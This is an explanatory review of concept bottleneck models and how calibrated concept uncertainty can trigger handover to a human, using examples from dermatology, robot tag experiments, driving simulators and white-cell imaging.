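# Using Calibrated Concept Uncertainty to Decide When an AI System Should Hand Over to a Human

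## Concepts inside a model and the handover to a human

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first estimates concepts, which are properties that people have words for, such as "obstacle ahead" or "streaks on the lesion", and then computes a decision from those estimates. A person can often check a concept by looking, so when the estimate for "streaks" is doubtful, the system can ask someone who can see the picture about that concept alone.

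To decide when to hand over to a human, the system needs a calibrated probability for each concept. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the concepts it rates at 80%, about 80% are present. The system also needs a trigger, a rule for how much uncertainty requires a handover. Much of the difficulty comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or calibrate the system and the data it processes in use. Under distribution shift, a model can be wrong about a concept and still give it a high probability.

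### The concept bottleneck model

The standard form comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. The input $x$ might be the pixels of a photograph. A concept detector $g$ maps $x$ to a list of concept estimates, and a front-end model $f$ maps that list to the final label, so the output is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concepts are a "bottleneck" because the label depends on the input only through them.

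Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, give an example from dermatology. Given an image of a skin lesion, the concept detector returns a probability for each of several concepts, including dots and irregular blood vessels. The front-end model then estimates a 62% probability of melanoma, but abstains because the required confidence is 90%. A human expert confirms that the dots and irregular vessels are present, which allows the model to decide.

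Doubt about the concepts turns into doubt about the label by averaging. Joren and colleagues run the front-end model on every combination of present and absent concepts and weight each result by the probability of that combination. Take two concepts and some invented numbers: the detector gives dots 60% and irregular vessels 70%, and the front-end model gives melanoma 95% if both are present, 50% for dots alone, 45% for irregular vessels alone and 5% for neither. Then

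$$0.42 \times 0.95 + 0.18 \times 0.50 + 0.28 \times 0.45 + 0.12 \times 0.05 \approx 0.62.$$

Once a person confirms both concepts, the predicted probability of melanoma becomes 95%. If the person finds neither, it becomes 5%, which is just as useful because the model can then rule out melanoma with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, and that the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known.

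The expert here made an intervention, which means that a human replaces the model's estimate of a concept with their own value while the system is in use, and the front-end model recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays, grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting two concepts cut the typical grading error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, their "human" was an oracle, a stand-in that always returned the value recorded in the dataset. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) object that real experts make mistakes and cost money, and that someone also has to notice when an intervention is needed.

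The two-stage design is still standard, as the definition in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows, but the source of the concepts has changed. Some newer variants use no human concept labels. Instead, a language model proposes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, supplies the labels, which are then only as reliable as CLIP. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points to another current form, in which the concepts are a fixed set of questions. A language model answers them, and a rule maps the answers to an action, such as allowing or blocking a software agent's next step.

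### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training modes. In independent training, developers fit the concept detector on images with concept labels and, separately, fit the front-end model on the true concept values. In sequential training they fit the detector first and then fit the front-end model on the detector's outputs. In joint training they fit both at once by minimising

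$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

The choice of training method matters once a human supplies concept values. An independently trained front-end model has learned from true concept values, which are what a good expert provides. A sequentially trained one has adapted to the detector's systematic errors, and Joren and colleagues warn that a correct value may then make its answer worse. On the knee x-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two without corrections (an error of 0.435 against 0.418) but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concepts.

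A small $\lambda$ also undermines the uncertainty estimates because it allows leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the label that is not part of the concepts' meaning. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained joint models on synthetic images of coloured shapes and lowered $\lambda$ step by step. The models kept nearly perfect accuracy on the label while their agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. On bird photographs with full concept supervision, the problem hardly appeared, and pairing a detector from one training run with a front-end model from another lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Still, the synthetic result means that good calibration on the final label is no evidence of good calibration on the concepts, so developers have to check the concepts directly.

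### What the human takes over

A system defers when it lets a human judge one concept, make the final decision, or control an agent, instead of acting on the model's own estimate.

Pugnana and colleagues give a definition that covers both concepts and final decisions. Each concept, and each final label, gets its own deferring system:

$$\Delta(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } s(x) = 0 \\ h(x) & \text{if } s(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

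Here $m$ is the model's answer, $h$ is the human's and $s$ is the selector that chooses between them. In selective prediction, the selector is a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. In learning to defer, the selector is trained to hand over cases where the human is more likely than the model to be right, so it accounts for the human's errors as well as the model's.

Handing over control of an agent differs from asking a human about one case, because an agent acts over many steps. A driver who takes the wheel from an automated car has to decide what happens next, and needs time to get ready. A milder option is to let a human correct the agent's concepts without taking control. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) built concepts into the controllers of small robots playing tag, so that an expert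 could overwrite a wrong concept at run time while the robot kept choosing its own actions.

Having a person check one concept can take much less work than handing over the whole case. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with a model that checks Sudoku boards, whose validity depends on 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A person who takes over a board has to check all 27, but in their example the model has a person check only the two most informative ones. Their measure of the benefit, WorkSaved, is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts that a person has to check per board. Checking a concept can also take less expertise. Joren and colleagues note that a layperson may be able to confirm that a bird's wing is red, whereas naming the species may take an expert.

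Even when Skirzyński and colleagues had every concept on the deferred boards verified, three of their four model types still could not decide 38% to 49% of those boards, because the front-end model's predictions remained uncertain for boards that broke only a few rules. In such cases, asking more questions about concepts only adds work, and a human has to make the final decision.

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. In papers on selective prediction, it is the share of cases that the model decides itself, or, more plainly, the automation rate. In work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible values instead of a single one, it is the probability that the set contains the true value, or set coverage. The two measures are largely unrelated, since a model that never abstains has an automation rate of 100% however often it is wrong. But the handover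 trigger connects them, because it selects which cases the model decides, and the usual conformal guarantee on set coverage is only an average over all cases. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), set coverage can be far lower among cases that a rule, such as a trigger, has picked out.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model may give a concept a probability near 50% because it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or because the input is ambiguous or noisy, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) uses the example of a restaurant review that calls the waiter "efficient, I suppose". A model might give the concept "service is positive" a probability of 60%. It may have seen few hedged phrases in training, in which case more examples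 would settle the matter. The sentence may also be ambivalent, in which case competent readers would continue to disagree about it. The distinction is long established, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to it.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend collecting more data where epistemic uncertainty is high, sending the case to human review where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and abstaining where both are. This is sensible advice for a developer who can retrain the model later, but it needs to change for a system that must act now, because there is no time to collect training data. A person who knows what the model never learned can resolve epistemic uncertainty immediately, but when the input itself is ambiguous, their judgment may be no better than the model's. They can still decide how to handle the ambiguity,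 for example by taking another photograph.

Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. Suppose all training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while in a second region a hidden bit fixes every label. Data from the first region carries no information about the hidden bit, however much of it there is, so predictions in the second region stay completely uncertain. A single label from the second region removes that uncertainty. Young also proved that disagreement among several trained copies of a model, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty does not change.

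The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the class of models a developer chooses. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that the same error can count as irreducible within one class and reducible once the developer picks a better one.

### Ways in which conditions change

In the simplest kind of shift the inputs change and their meaning does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. (The same literature uses "concept shift" for a change in the correct labels of unchanged inputs, which has nothing to do with concepts in the present sense.)

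Robots also face changed dynamics. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish a perception gap, where the sensors report something different than in simulation for the same situation, from a dynamics gap, where the same action in the same situation leads to a different result. For example, if a battery's voltage drops under load, the motors produce less torque than they did in simulation. Each camera image may look ordinary while the robot keeps falling short of where it should be. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping among the symptoms, and notes that any such gap grows in a closed loop, where each action affects the next observation.

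A spurious correlation in the training data can also disappear at test time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes training images in which every square is red and every ellipse yellow, followed by test images in which shape and colour vary freely. Concept detectors can fail in the same way. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez observe that if wings always appear against a blue background, a detector may treat the background as evidence for "wings", even when it learned from correct concept labels. Koh and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of background in training and shuffling the pairings for the test. A model without concepts misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the concept bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck helped because many species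 share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds. However, the concept estimates still had an error rate of about 7%, compared with 3% on the ordinary photographs.

Finally, a concept can take a value that never occurred in training. Skirzyński and colleagues had models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types. The training pictures covered six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list named only those six. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. Even after a human who made no mistakes had corrected every concept, the models classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest, because the list had no entry for the new foot shapes.

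These shifts often occur together. Across more than 100,000 trained models, Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts usually did more damage than single ones, although the hardest shift in a combination tended to determine how difficult the combination was.

### What the trigger depends on

Whether uncertainty is a good basis for handing over is therefore an empirical question. It depends on whether the system's uncertainty rises early enough, and on the right concepts, when its concepts go wrong.

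In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and found that the concept probabilities moved clearly towards 50%, meaning that uncertainty rose. Noise is a favourable case because it damages the evidence that the detector relies on. A detector that has learned to infer "wings" from a blue background may report wings with high confidence when the background is blue but there is no bird, and a threshold on uncertainty would not catch that error.

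Timing matters mostly for agents, because even an accurate warning is useless if it comes after the robot has hit the obstacle. The system must also be uncertain about the right concepts. If it becomes uncertain about "streaks" when its mistake concerns "dots", the expert will spend time answering a question that doesn't improve the diagnosis.

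## Finding which concepts fail when a robot leaves simulation

Before choosing a handover trigger, developers need to know which concepts the system misjudges outside simulation, and which of those errors change what it does. A large error in one concept may hardly affect the decision, while a smaller error in another may make it wrong.

To find the errors, developers run the concept detector in both settings and compare its estimates with the true values, concept by concept. To find out which errors matter, they correct some of the concepts and see how much performance returns. If $W(S)$ is the success rate when the concepts in the set $S$ have their true values, then correcting $S$ is worth

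$$W(S) - W(\varnothing),$$

where $W(\varnothing)$ is the success rate without corrections. Zabounidis and colleagues took both measurements in their 2023 experiment with robots playing tag. None of the newer studies discussed below did so on a physical robot.

### Robots playing tag

In the game, two robots defend a goal against two attackers. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes the opponent from play. The defenders win if they tag both attackers or if time runs out. The attackers followed one of three scripts: sweep in from the left, sweep in from the right, or move at random. Zabounidis and colleagues trained only the defenders, using reinforcement learning in simulation, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They then ran the same controller, without retraining, on four small Khepera IV robots in a play area six feet square.

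The "hard" version of the controller chooses its actions using only five concepts. It won 83% of games in simulation but only 25% on the real robots. When an oracle that knew the true values corrected every wrong concept at every time step, the win rate on the real robots rose to 95%. So the front-end model could still win when it received correct concepts, and errors in the concept detector caused most of the drop in performance. In simulation, the same corrections raised the win rate only to 84%. The corrected robots may have done better in reality than in simulation because real attackers move and turn more slowly and are easier to tag.

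The errors for each concept were as follows.

| Concept | Meaning | Error measure | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | angle to each opponent | mean squared error (radians) | 0.10 | 3.48 |
| Position | distance to each opponent | mean squared error (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Strategy | which script the attackers follow | share wrong | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Target | which opponent to pursue | share wrong | 0.20 | 0.92 |
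| Range | whether an opponent is close enough to tag | share wrong | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The rows use different units, so each needs its own point of comparison. The root-mean-square error for orientation grew from about 18 degrees to about 107 degrees. If opponents stood in all directions equally often, a detector that always answered "straight ahead" would have a mean squared error of about 3.3, so the learned detector was probably no better than that on the real robots. For strategy, guessing among three equally likely scripts would be wrong 67% of the time, so the detector still carried a little information.

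Target is the strangest case. There were only two opponents to choose from, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time, but the detector picked the wrong one 92% of the time. An uncertainty-based trigger would catch this only if the detector's confidence also fell, which Zabounidis and colleagues did not examine.

Range held steady at 4% even though it depends on distance and angle, and the estimates of both had collapsed. This is probably because opponents are seldom close enough to tag, so "no" is nearly always the right answer. Accuracy can mislead in the same way in medicine. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, trained concept-based models on breast ultrasound images with six expert-labelled features. On one public dataset, the detector was right about calcifications 94% of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have been right 95%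 of the time. For the margin of the lesion, the detector scored 27%, against 60% for the most common answer. It fell short of this benchmark on all six features, even though the test images came from the same source as the training images. An audit that lists only accuracies would miss this, so it should also list how often the most common answer is right.

### Which errors lose games

Zabounidis and colleagues then let the oracle correct only some of the concepts. The intervals in the last column are exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 20 real games per row.

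| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots | Interval (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 | 9–49% |
| Range, strategy, target | 0.84 | 0.20 | 6–44% |
| Range, target, orientation, position | 0.81 | 0.60 | 36–81% |
| Orientation, position | 0.78 | 0.80 | 56–94% |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 | 75–99.9% |

Correcting all five concepts recovered 70 percentage points, and correcting only orientation and position recovered 55. Correcting the other three recovered nothing, although target was wrong 92% of the time. A developer who looked only at error rates might have had the system ask the human about the target, which would not have helped. A separate test in simulation gave a consistent result. Controllers trained without orientation and position won 23% of games, while controllers trained on only those two concepts won 80%.

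Strategy still matters, since correcting it once the other four concepts were right raised the win rate from 60% to 95%. The value of a correction depends on which other concepts are already right. For example, knowing that the attackers are coming from the left is of little use to a robot that cannot tell where they are. Developers therefore cannot test concepts one at a time and add up the gains.

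In the table, correcting four concepts gave fewer wins (12 out of 20) than correcting two (16 out of 20). This may be chance, since the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Zabounidis and colleagues offer two other explanations: correcting range and target made errors about strategy more frequent, and robots with only orientation and position corrected collided more with the others, which made opponents easier to tag. The first could happen to any agent, because a correction changes where the robot goes and therefore changes the detector's next inputs.

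Partial corrections can also do harm without any such feedback. Suppose a robot is meant to chase the nearer of two opponents, who are 2 and 1.5 metres away, and it overestimates both distances by a metre. It compares 3 with 2.5 and chooses correctly. If a person corrects only the first distance, the robot compares 2 with 2.5 and chases the wrong opponent. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call a correction harmful when it raises the expected loss. They argue that partial corrections deserve particular attention because users will rarely check every concept.

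Simulated driving provides an even clearer example of a helpful error. In *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that changes familiar scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, two driving models drove past a parked vehicle successfully because they misjudged which way it was facing, defaulting to the orientation they had seen in training. In another scene, one of the same models correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still predicted full-speed driving, which caused a collision. Correcting the concept "vehicle ahead" could not have prevented that crash, because the concept was already right.

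### Choosing which subsets to test

Five concepts have 32 subsets, so a complete test at 20 games each would take 640 games. Tests on stored images take much less work because an image stays the same whatever someone corrects, so Lai and colleagues could evaluate all 62 partial corrections of their six ultrasound features. For a robot, it makes sense to correct all the concepts first. If performance does not recover, the fault is outside the listed concepts or in the front-end model, and there is little point in testing subsets. If it does recover, developers can correct each group of related concepts alone, then everything except that group.

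Starting every condition from the same positions also helps. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a test of robot arms, used the same 45 layouts for five controllers, both in simulation and on a real robot. The controllers ranked in the same order in both settings, although every controller scored higher in simulation. On the real robot, two of the controllers had 29 and 24 successes, which was not a statistically clear difference (p = 0.30). The benchmark measures success on whole tasks, not errors for individual concepts, but this result suggests that 45 layouts may be too few to rank corrections that differ by ten percentage points.

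The potential gain from correcting concepts also depends on which concepts the developer chose. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that picks concepts by their relevance to the agent's choices. The experiments used deliberately weakened controllers in simulation and corrected a random subset of the chosen concepts. Compared with other selection methods, this one raised the reward after correction by 87% in a grid world and 40% in a pole-balancing task, but by only 4% and 0.5% in two Atari games.

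### Limits of the tag experiment

The rise from 25% to 95% is too large to attribute to luck, even with 20 games. It was the only improvement from corrections, in any version of the game, that Zabounidis and colleagues found statistically significant. It is less certain how well the result applies to other robots.

A motion-capture system measured the robots' positions and orientations and passed them to the controller in the expected format, so the robots did not have to interpret camera images. The real robots differed from the simulated ones mostly in their dynamics, that is, in how they accelerated, turned and responded to commands. Tagged robots vanish in simulation, but the real ones had to drive off the field and got in the way for a while. A robot that relies on cameras could fail on quite different concepts.

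This makes the orientation error more puzzling, because the input already contained every robot's position and orientation, and a few lines of trigonometry would have given the angle to each opponent. The learned detector, which also keeps a memory of earlier time steps, apparently could not recover that angle from unfamiliar movements. An error in converting the motion-capture data, such as a different convention for angles, would produce the same result. In either case, the best remedy is to repair or replace the detector for that concept, and handing over to a human is unnecessary.

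The concepts that mattered most in this experiment would also be the hardest for a human to supply in real time. A spectator could call out that the attackers are coming from the left, but nobody could enter two angles and two distances for each defender at every time step.

The oracle was always right and never had to wait for the detector to signal uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that correct concepts can rescue a transferred controller, but not whether the robot could have recognised when to ask for help.

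A second version of the controller, the "soft" model, won 10% of the real games without corrections and none with them. It had a residual path, an extra channel that carries unlabelled information around the concepts. Such a path can undermine corrections because a human cannot correct the information in it. But the soft model also lacked the concepts of orientation and position, so the oracle could correct only range, strategy and target. The hard model gained nothing from those three corrections either, which makes the soft model's result weak evidence against residual paths.

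Using concepts did not in itself protect a controller from failing when it moved from simulation to real robots. A controller without any concepts won 19% of games in simulation and 35% on the real robots, more than either concept-based model without corrections. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever its opponents did, and this crude strategy still worked on real robots.

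### Concept errors in newer studies

Measurements of each concept's error before and after a change of conditions are still hard to find, partly because the comparison needs matching data. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tests whether models encode four concepts, including an object's presence and orientation, using pairs of images that differ in only one concept. The study uses synthetic images because such pairs are easy to make in a simulator but very hard to photograph in real traffic. It leaves open whether the findings hold for real images.

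Some driving studies infer the faulty concept from the type of accident. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), developers trained controllers on a simulator's bird's-eye view of the road, then replaced it with a noisier view computed from a single camera. Each controller drove 30 test episodes, still in simulation, and the best completed 8. One controller ran red lights in 16 episodes and another collided in 12. The study attributes both problems to the noisier view, which makes obstacles and traffic lights harder to judge. That is plausible, but counting accidents can't replace measuring the concepts, because *Fail2Drive* shows that a car may also crash into something it has correctly detected.

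Another approach measures how much a system relies on each concept. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,126 real road images with synthetic copies of the same scenes. For each image, it searched for a small change that would alter the system's output and recorded how much of that change fell on each concept, such as roads, buildings or cars. A system that marks the drivable area relied more on cars, poles and walls in the synthetic images than in the real ones, and less on buildings and fences. The results for a steering system are less trustworthy, because in a check of 50 synthetic images the search typically ended 0.40 away from its target output, while the threshold for success was 0.08.

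Reliance is different from error, because a system can rely heavily on a concept that it estimates correctly. The method is still useful because a system can give the same outputs on real and synthetic images while relying on different concepts. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with ten image generators, found at most a weak and inconsistent relation between how well a system's outputs matched across the two kinds of images and how well the evidence behind those outputs matched.

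Medical images change between laboratories much as a robot's surroundings change between simulation and reality. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a concept bottleneck model that classified white blood cells with 99.8% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 37% on images made with different stains and equipment. To find the responsible concepts without new concept labels, they recorded the usual strength of each concept estimate for each cell type, then looked for large deviations in four labelled images per type from the new source. They raised accuracy to 55% by setting concepts that had become misleading to zero and doubling useful ones that had become too weak.

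This is an easy way to list concepts that may be failing, but a deviation is not always an error. In one of their examples, the cytoplasm, the material around the cell's nucleus, looks mostly blue in the training images and pink in the new ones. If the detector outputs "pink", it is right about the image, but the front-end model's link between colour and cell type is outdated. Asking an expert about the colour would only confirm the detector's output. True concept values for even a small sample of new images would distinguish detector errors from real changes in the images.

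### Corrections and diagnosis without an audit

People can also correct a robot after it leaves simulation without naming any concept. In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm in simulation on four furniture-assembly skills, including inserting and screwing in parts, then ran it on real furniture while a person watched. When the robot made a mistake or got stuck, the person took over by remote control. A second model learned the difference between the robot's position before and after each correction, and a learned gate controlled when to apply the learned corrections.

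The combined system succeeded in 81% of trials on average, ranging from 45% for inserting a part to 100% for stabilising one. In five further settings, the researchers widened the gap between simulation and reality, for example by adding errors to the robot's perception or changing the dynamics. Success there averaged 77%, compared with 18% for the best competing method. When a person replaced the gate and decided when to apply the learned corrections, success was 82%, so the gate made that choice about as well as a human. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation that people still had to decide when to step in while the system was collecting corrections. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) continues this work by using human corrections to train a perception module shared by several tasks, but it also needs an operator to anticipate the failure.

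This approach needs no list of concepts and no true values, which helps with tasks that are hard to put into words. But a corrected movement does not show why the robot made the mistake. A person may push the arm to the left because the robot misjudged the distance or because its motor fell short, and the recorded correction looks the same in both cases.

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, tried to find the cause of a robot's failure by editing images of the scene. Suppose a robot that has only handled ceramic and metal mugs fails to fetch a glass one. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then changes the colour of one object in the image, or the material of another, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot's existing controller act as the user did. If the robot succeeds once the mug is ceramic, the material is the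 likely cause. The user then says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the system retrains the controller on copies of the demonstration with different materials.

In a study with 20 people and three simulated environments, users who saw such an edited scene were significantly better at naming the concept that had caused the failure. In an earlier pilot, five people worked without this help, and none of them identified the right concepts more often than chance, which suggests that watching a robot fail is a poor way to find out which concept is at fault. But the method needs a list of concepts that might have changed and software that can edit each of them realistically. Its search also tried every possible edit, which soon becomes impractical in a cluttered room.

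## Estimating how uncertain each concept is

An audit shows which concepts a system often gets wrong, but a handover trigger needs an uncertainty estimate for each case, such as how uncertain the concept "streaks" is in a given image. Developers can compute this estimate from the detector's probability, from the disagreement among several detectors, or from an extra output trained to estimate it.

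### One probability per concept

If a detector gives a concept the probability $p$, three common measures of the concept's uncertainty are the distance of $p$ from 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no variable, and the entropy.

$$|p-\tfrac12|, \qquad p(1-p), \qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is greatest at $p=0.5$, where the distance is zero and entropy and variance reach their maximum. All three measures rank concepts in the same order, so the choice among them matters only when a system sums them over many concepts. At $p=0.01$, entropy is 8% of its maximum and variance is 4%, so relative to those maximums, a long list of nearly certain concepts adds twice as much to the total under entropy as under variance.

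These measures take almost no extra computation and are often useful. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) corrected concepts on bird photographs one at a time. Accuracy rose much faster when they started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5 than when they picked concepts at random.

All three depend entirely on $p$, which may be overconfident. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bird with a white belly. A standard model gave "white underparts" a probability of 1.00. When the researchers covered the bird, the probability fell to 0.01, so the model was now nearly certain that the belly was not white. Its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.00 to 0.04.

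Part of the problem is that developers usually train on randomly cropped images. A crop may cut off the belly while the label still says "white underparts", which teaches the detector to give high probabilities to features that are not in the image. Penaloza and colleagues propose a different training loss, concept preference optimisation. It samples a value for each concept from the detector's probabilities and updates the detector only on concepts where that value differs from the label. If the detector gives the labelled value a probability of $q$, the standard loss pushes it towards the label in proportion to $1-q$, and the new loss does so, on average, in proportion to $(1-q)^2$. At $q=0.9$ the average push is ten times weaker, so probabilities are less likely to drift to the extremes.

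This adds about 5% to the training time. When the researchers covered the white-bellied bird, the new model's probability fell from 0.71 to 0.53 and its uncertainty rose from 0.82 to 1.00. But 0.82 is already high for an uncovered bird, and the model tends to be more uncertain about most concepts, so a fixed threshold would produce more calls to a human. Over many images with randomly placed blocks, the new model reacted only modestly better than the standard one. The main difference was that the standard model's uncertainty rose for just a few concepts, while the new model's rose more evenly.

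### Disagreement among several heads

A single probability cannot separate an ambiguous image from a gap in the detector's knowledge. Rescaling it afterwards, for instance by Platt scaling, does not help, because two cases with the same $p$ receive the same new value. Comparing several detectors, or several output layers ("heads") on one shared network, can help. Suppose five heads estimate "streaks" in two images:

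| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the heads | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Average entropy of the heads | 0.999 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Difference between these entropies | 0.001 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Variance of the outputs | 0.0002 | 0.145 |

The average entropy of the heads is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. What remains of the total is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

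$$U_{\text{epistemic}} = H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $M$ outputs. Every head is undecided about image A, which suggests that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because it is blurred. On image B, four heads are confident and contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to read such an image.

A dermatologist can probably judge the concept in image B at a glance. Two dermatologists might disagree about image A, so a sharper photograph may help more than an answer. If the system still asks about the concept, it should accept an answer such as "60%", because a yes or no would give it false certainty. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes models trained on concept values between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no labels, which allows such answers.

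Real detectors can be just as divided as the heads for image B. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five detectors separately on bird photographs. For one picture of a groove-billed ani, their probabilities for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The mean is 0.52, close to a coin flip, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.68 bits out of a possible 1. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

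When heads agree on a probability near 0.5, their agreement is weaker evidence about the source of the uncertainty than disagreement would be. Heads trained on the same data can share a gap in knowledge, and Young's proof shows that disagreement can vanish while the real uncertainty stays the same. Developers should therefore check whether people disagree about a concept before treating it as ambiguous.

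### Credal intervals

Mukherjee and colleagues build that check into their model, CREDENCE. It gives each concept a credal interval, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest output of the heads, so it would be 0.48 to 0.52 for image A and 0.05 to 0.95 for image B. The variance of the heads' outputs is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning to predict whether human annotators disagree about the concept.

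If the front-end model is linear, a concept with weight $w$ can move the label's score by at most $|w|$ times the width of the concept's interval. With a weight of 2, that is 0.08 for image A and 1.8 for image B.

The interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability, and it gets wider as developers add heads. In tests on restaurant reviews, the average width was 0.112 with five heads and 0.195 with twenty, so a threshold on the width has to change with the number of heads. Because the five heads share one large network, training took only 1.2 times as long as for a standard model and each prediction 1.4 times as long, compared with five times for five complete models.

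On these reviews, the ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. But to get this result, developers need labels from several people for each concept. Without them, the best variant reached 0.523.

Mukherjee and colleagues then split the reviews at the median of each kind of uncertainty and measured how often the final label was right:

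| | Low ambiguity | High ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Low epistemic uncertainty | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| High epistemic uncertainty | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Sending a case to a human when only its ambiguity is high gives people a say in contested cases, but here it sends them the group where the model is most often right, with 85.7% accuracy. A system that calls humans to prevent errors would start with the group where accuracy is 56.6%. Any reader can understand one restaurant review in that group, which praises the lobster macaroni and calls the service terrible.

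Another of their experiments seems to favour asking about ambiguous concepts. On a second set of texts, SST-2, correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, while correcting the five with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised it by 2.1. But the corrections came from stored labels, which a language model had generated, and such labels give a definite answer even where people would not agree on one. The experiment shows that the ambiguous concepts influenced the final label, and leaves open whether a human could have resolved them. (A similar result for restaurant reviews is hard to interpret, because that dataset has only four concepts to correct.)

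### Distributions over concepts

ProbCBM, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents each concept $k$ by an embedding, a list of $D$ numbers, and predicts a Gaussian distribution for that list instead of fixed values. The uncertainty is the product of the variances:

$$z_k \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_k(x),\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{k1}^2,\dots,\sigma_{kD}^2)\big), \qquad U_k=\prod_{d=1}^{D}\sigma_{kd}^2 .$$

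According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this uncertainty rose in the original experiments when the relevant part of an image was hidden, and it was higher where the concepts were less accurate. But when Penaloza and colleagues covered parts of bird photographs, ProbCBM's uncertainty hardly changed, and it was often low for concepts that were difficult to see. For one photograph of a bird labelled as having grey legs, the standard model gave "grey legs" a probability of 50% and the model with the new loss gave 62%. ProbCBM gave 0%, with an uncertainty of only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

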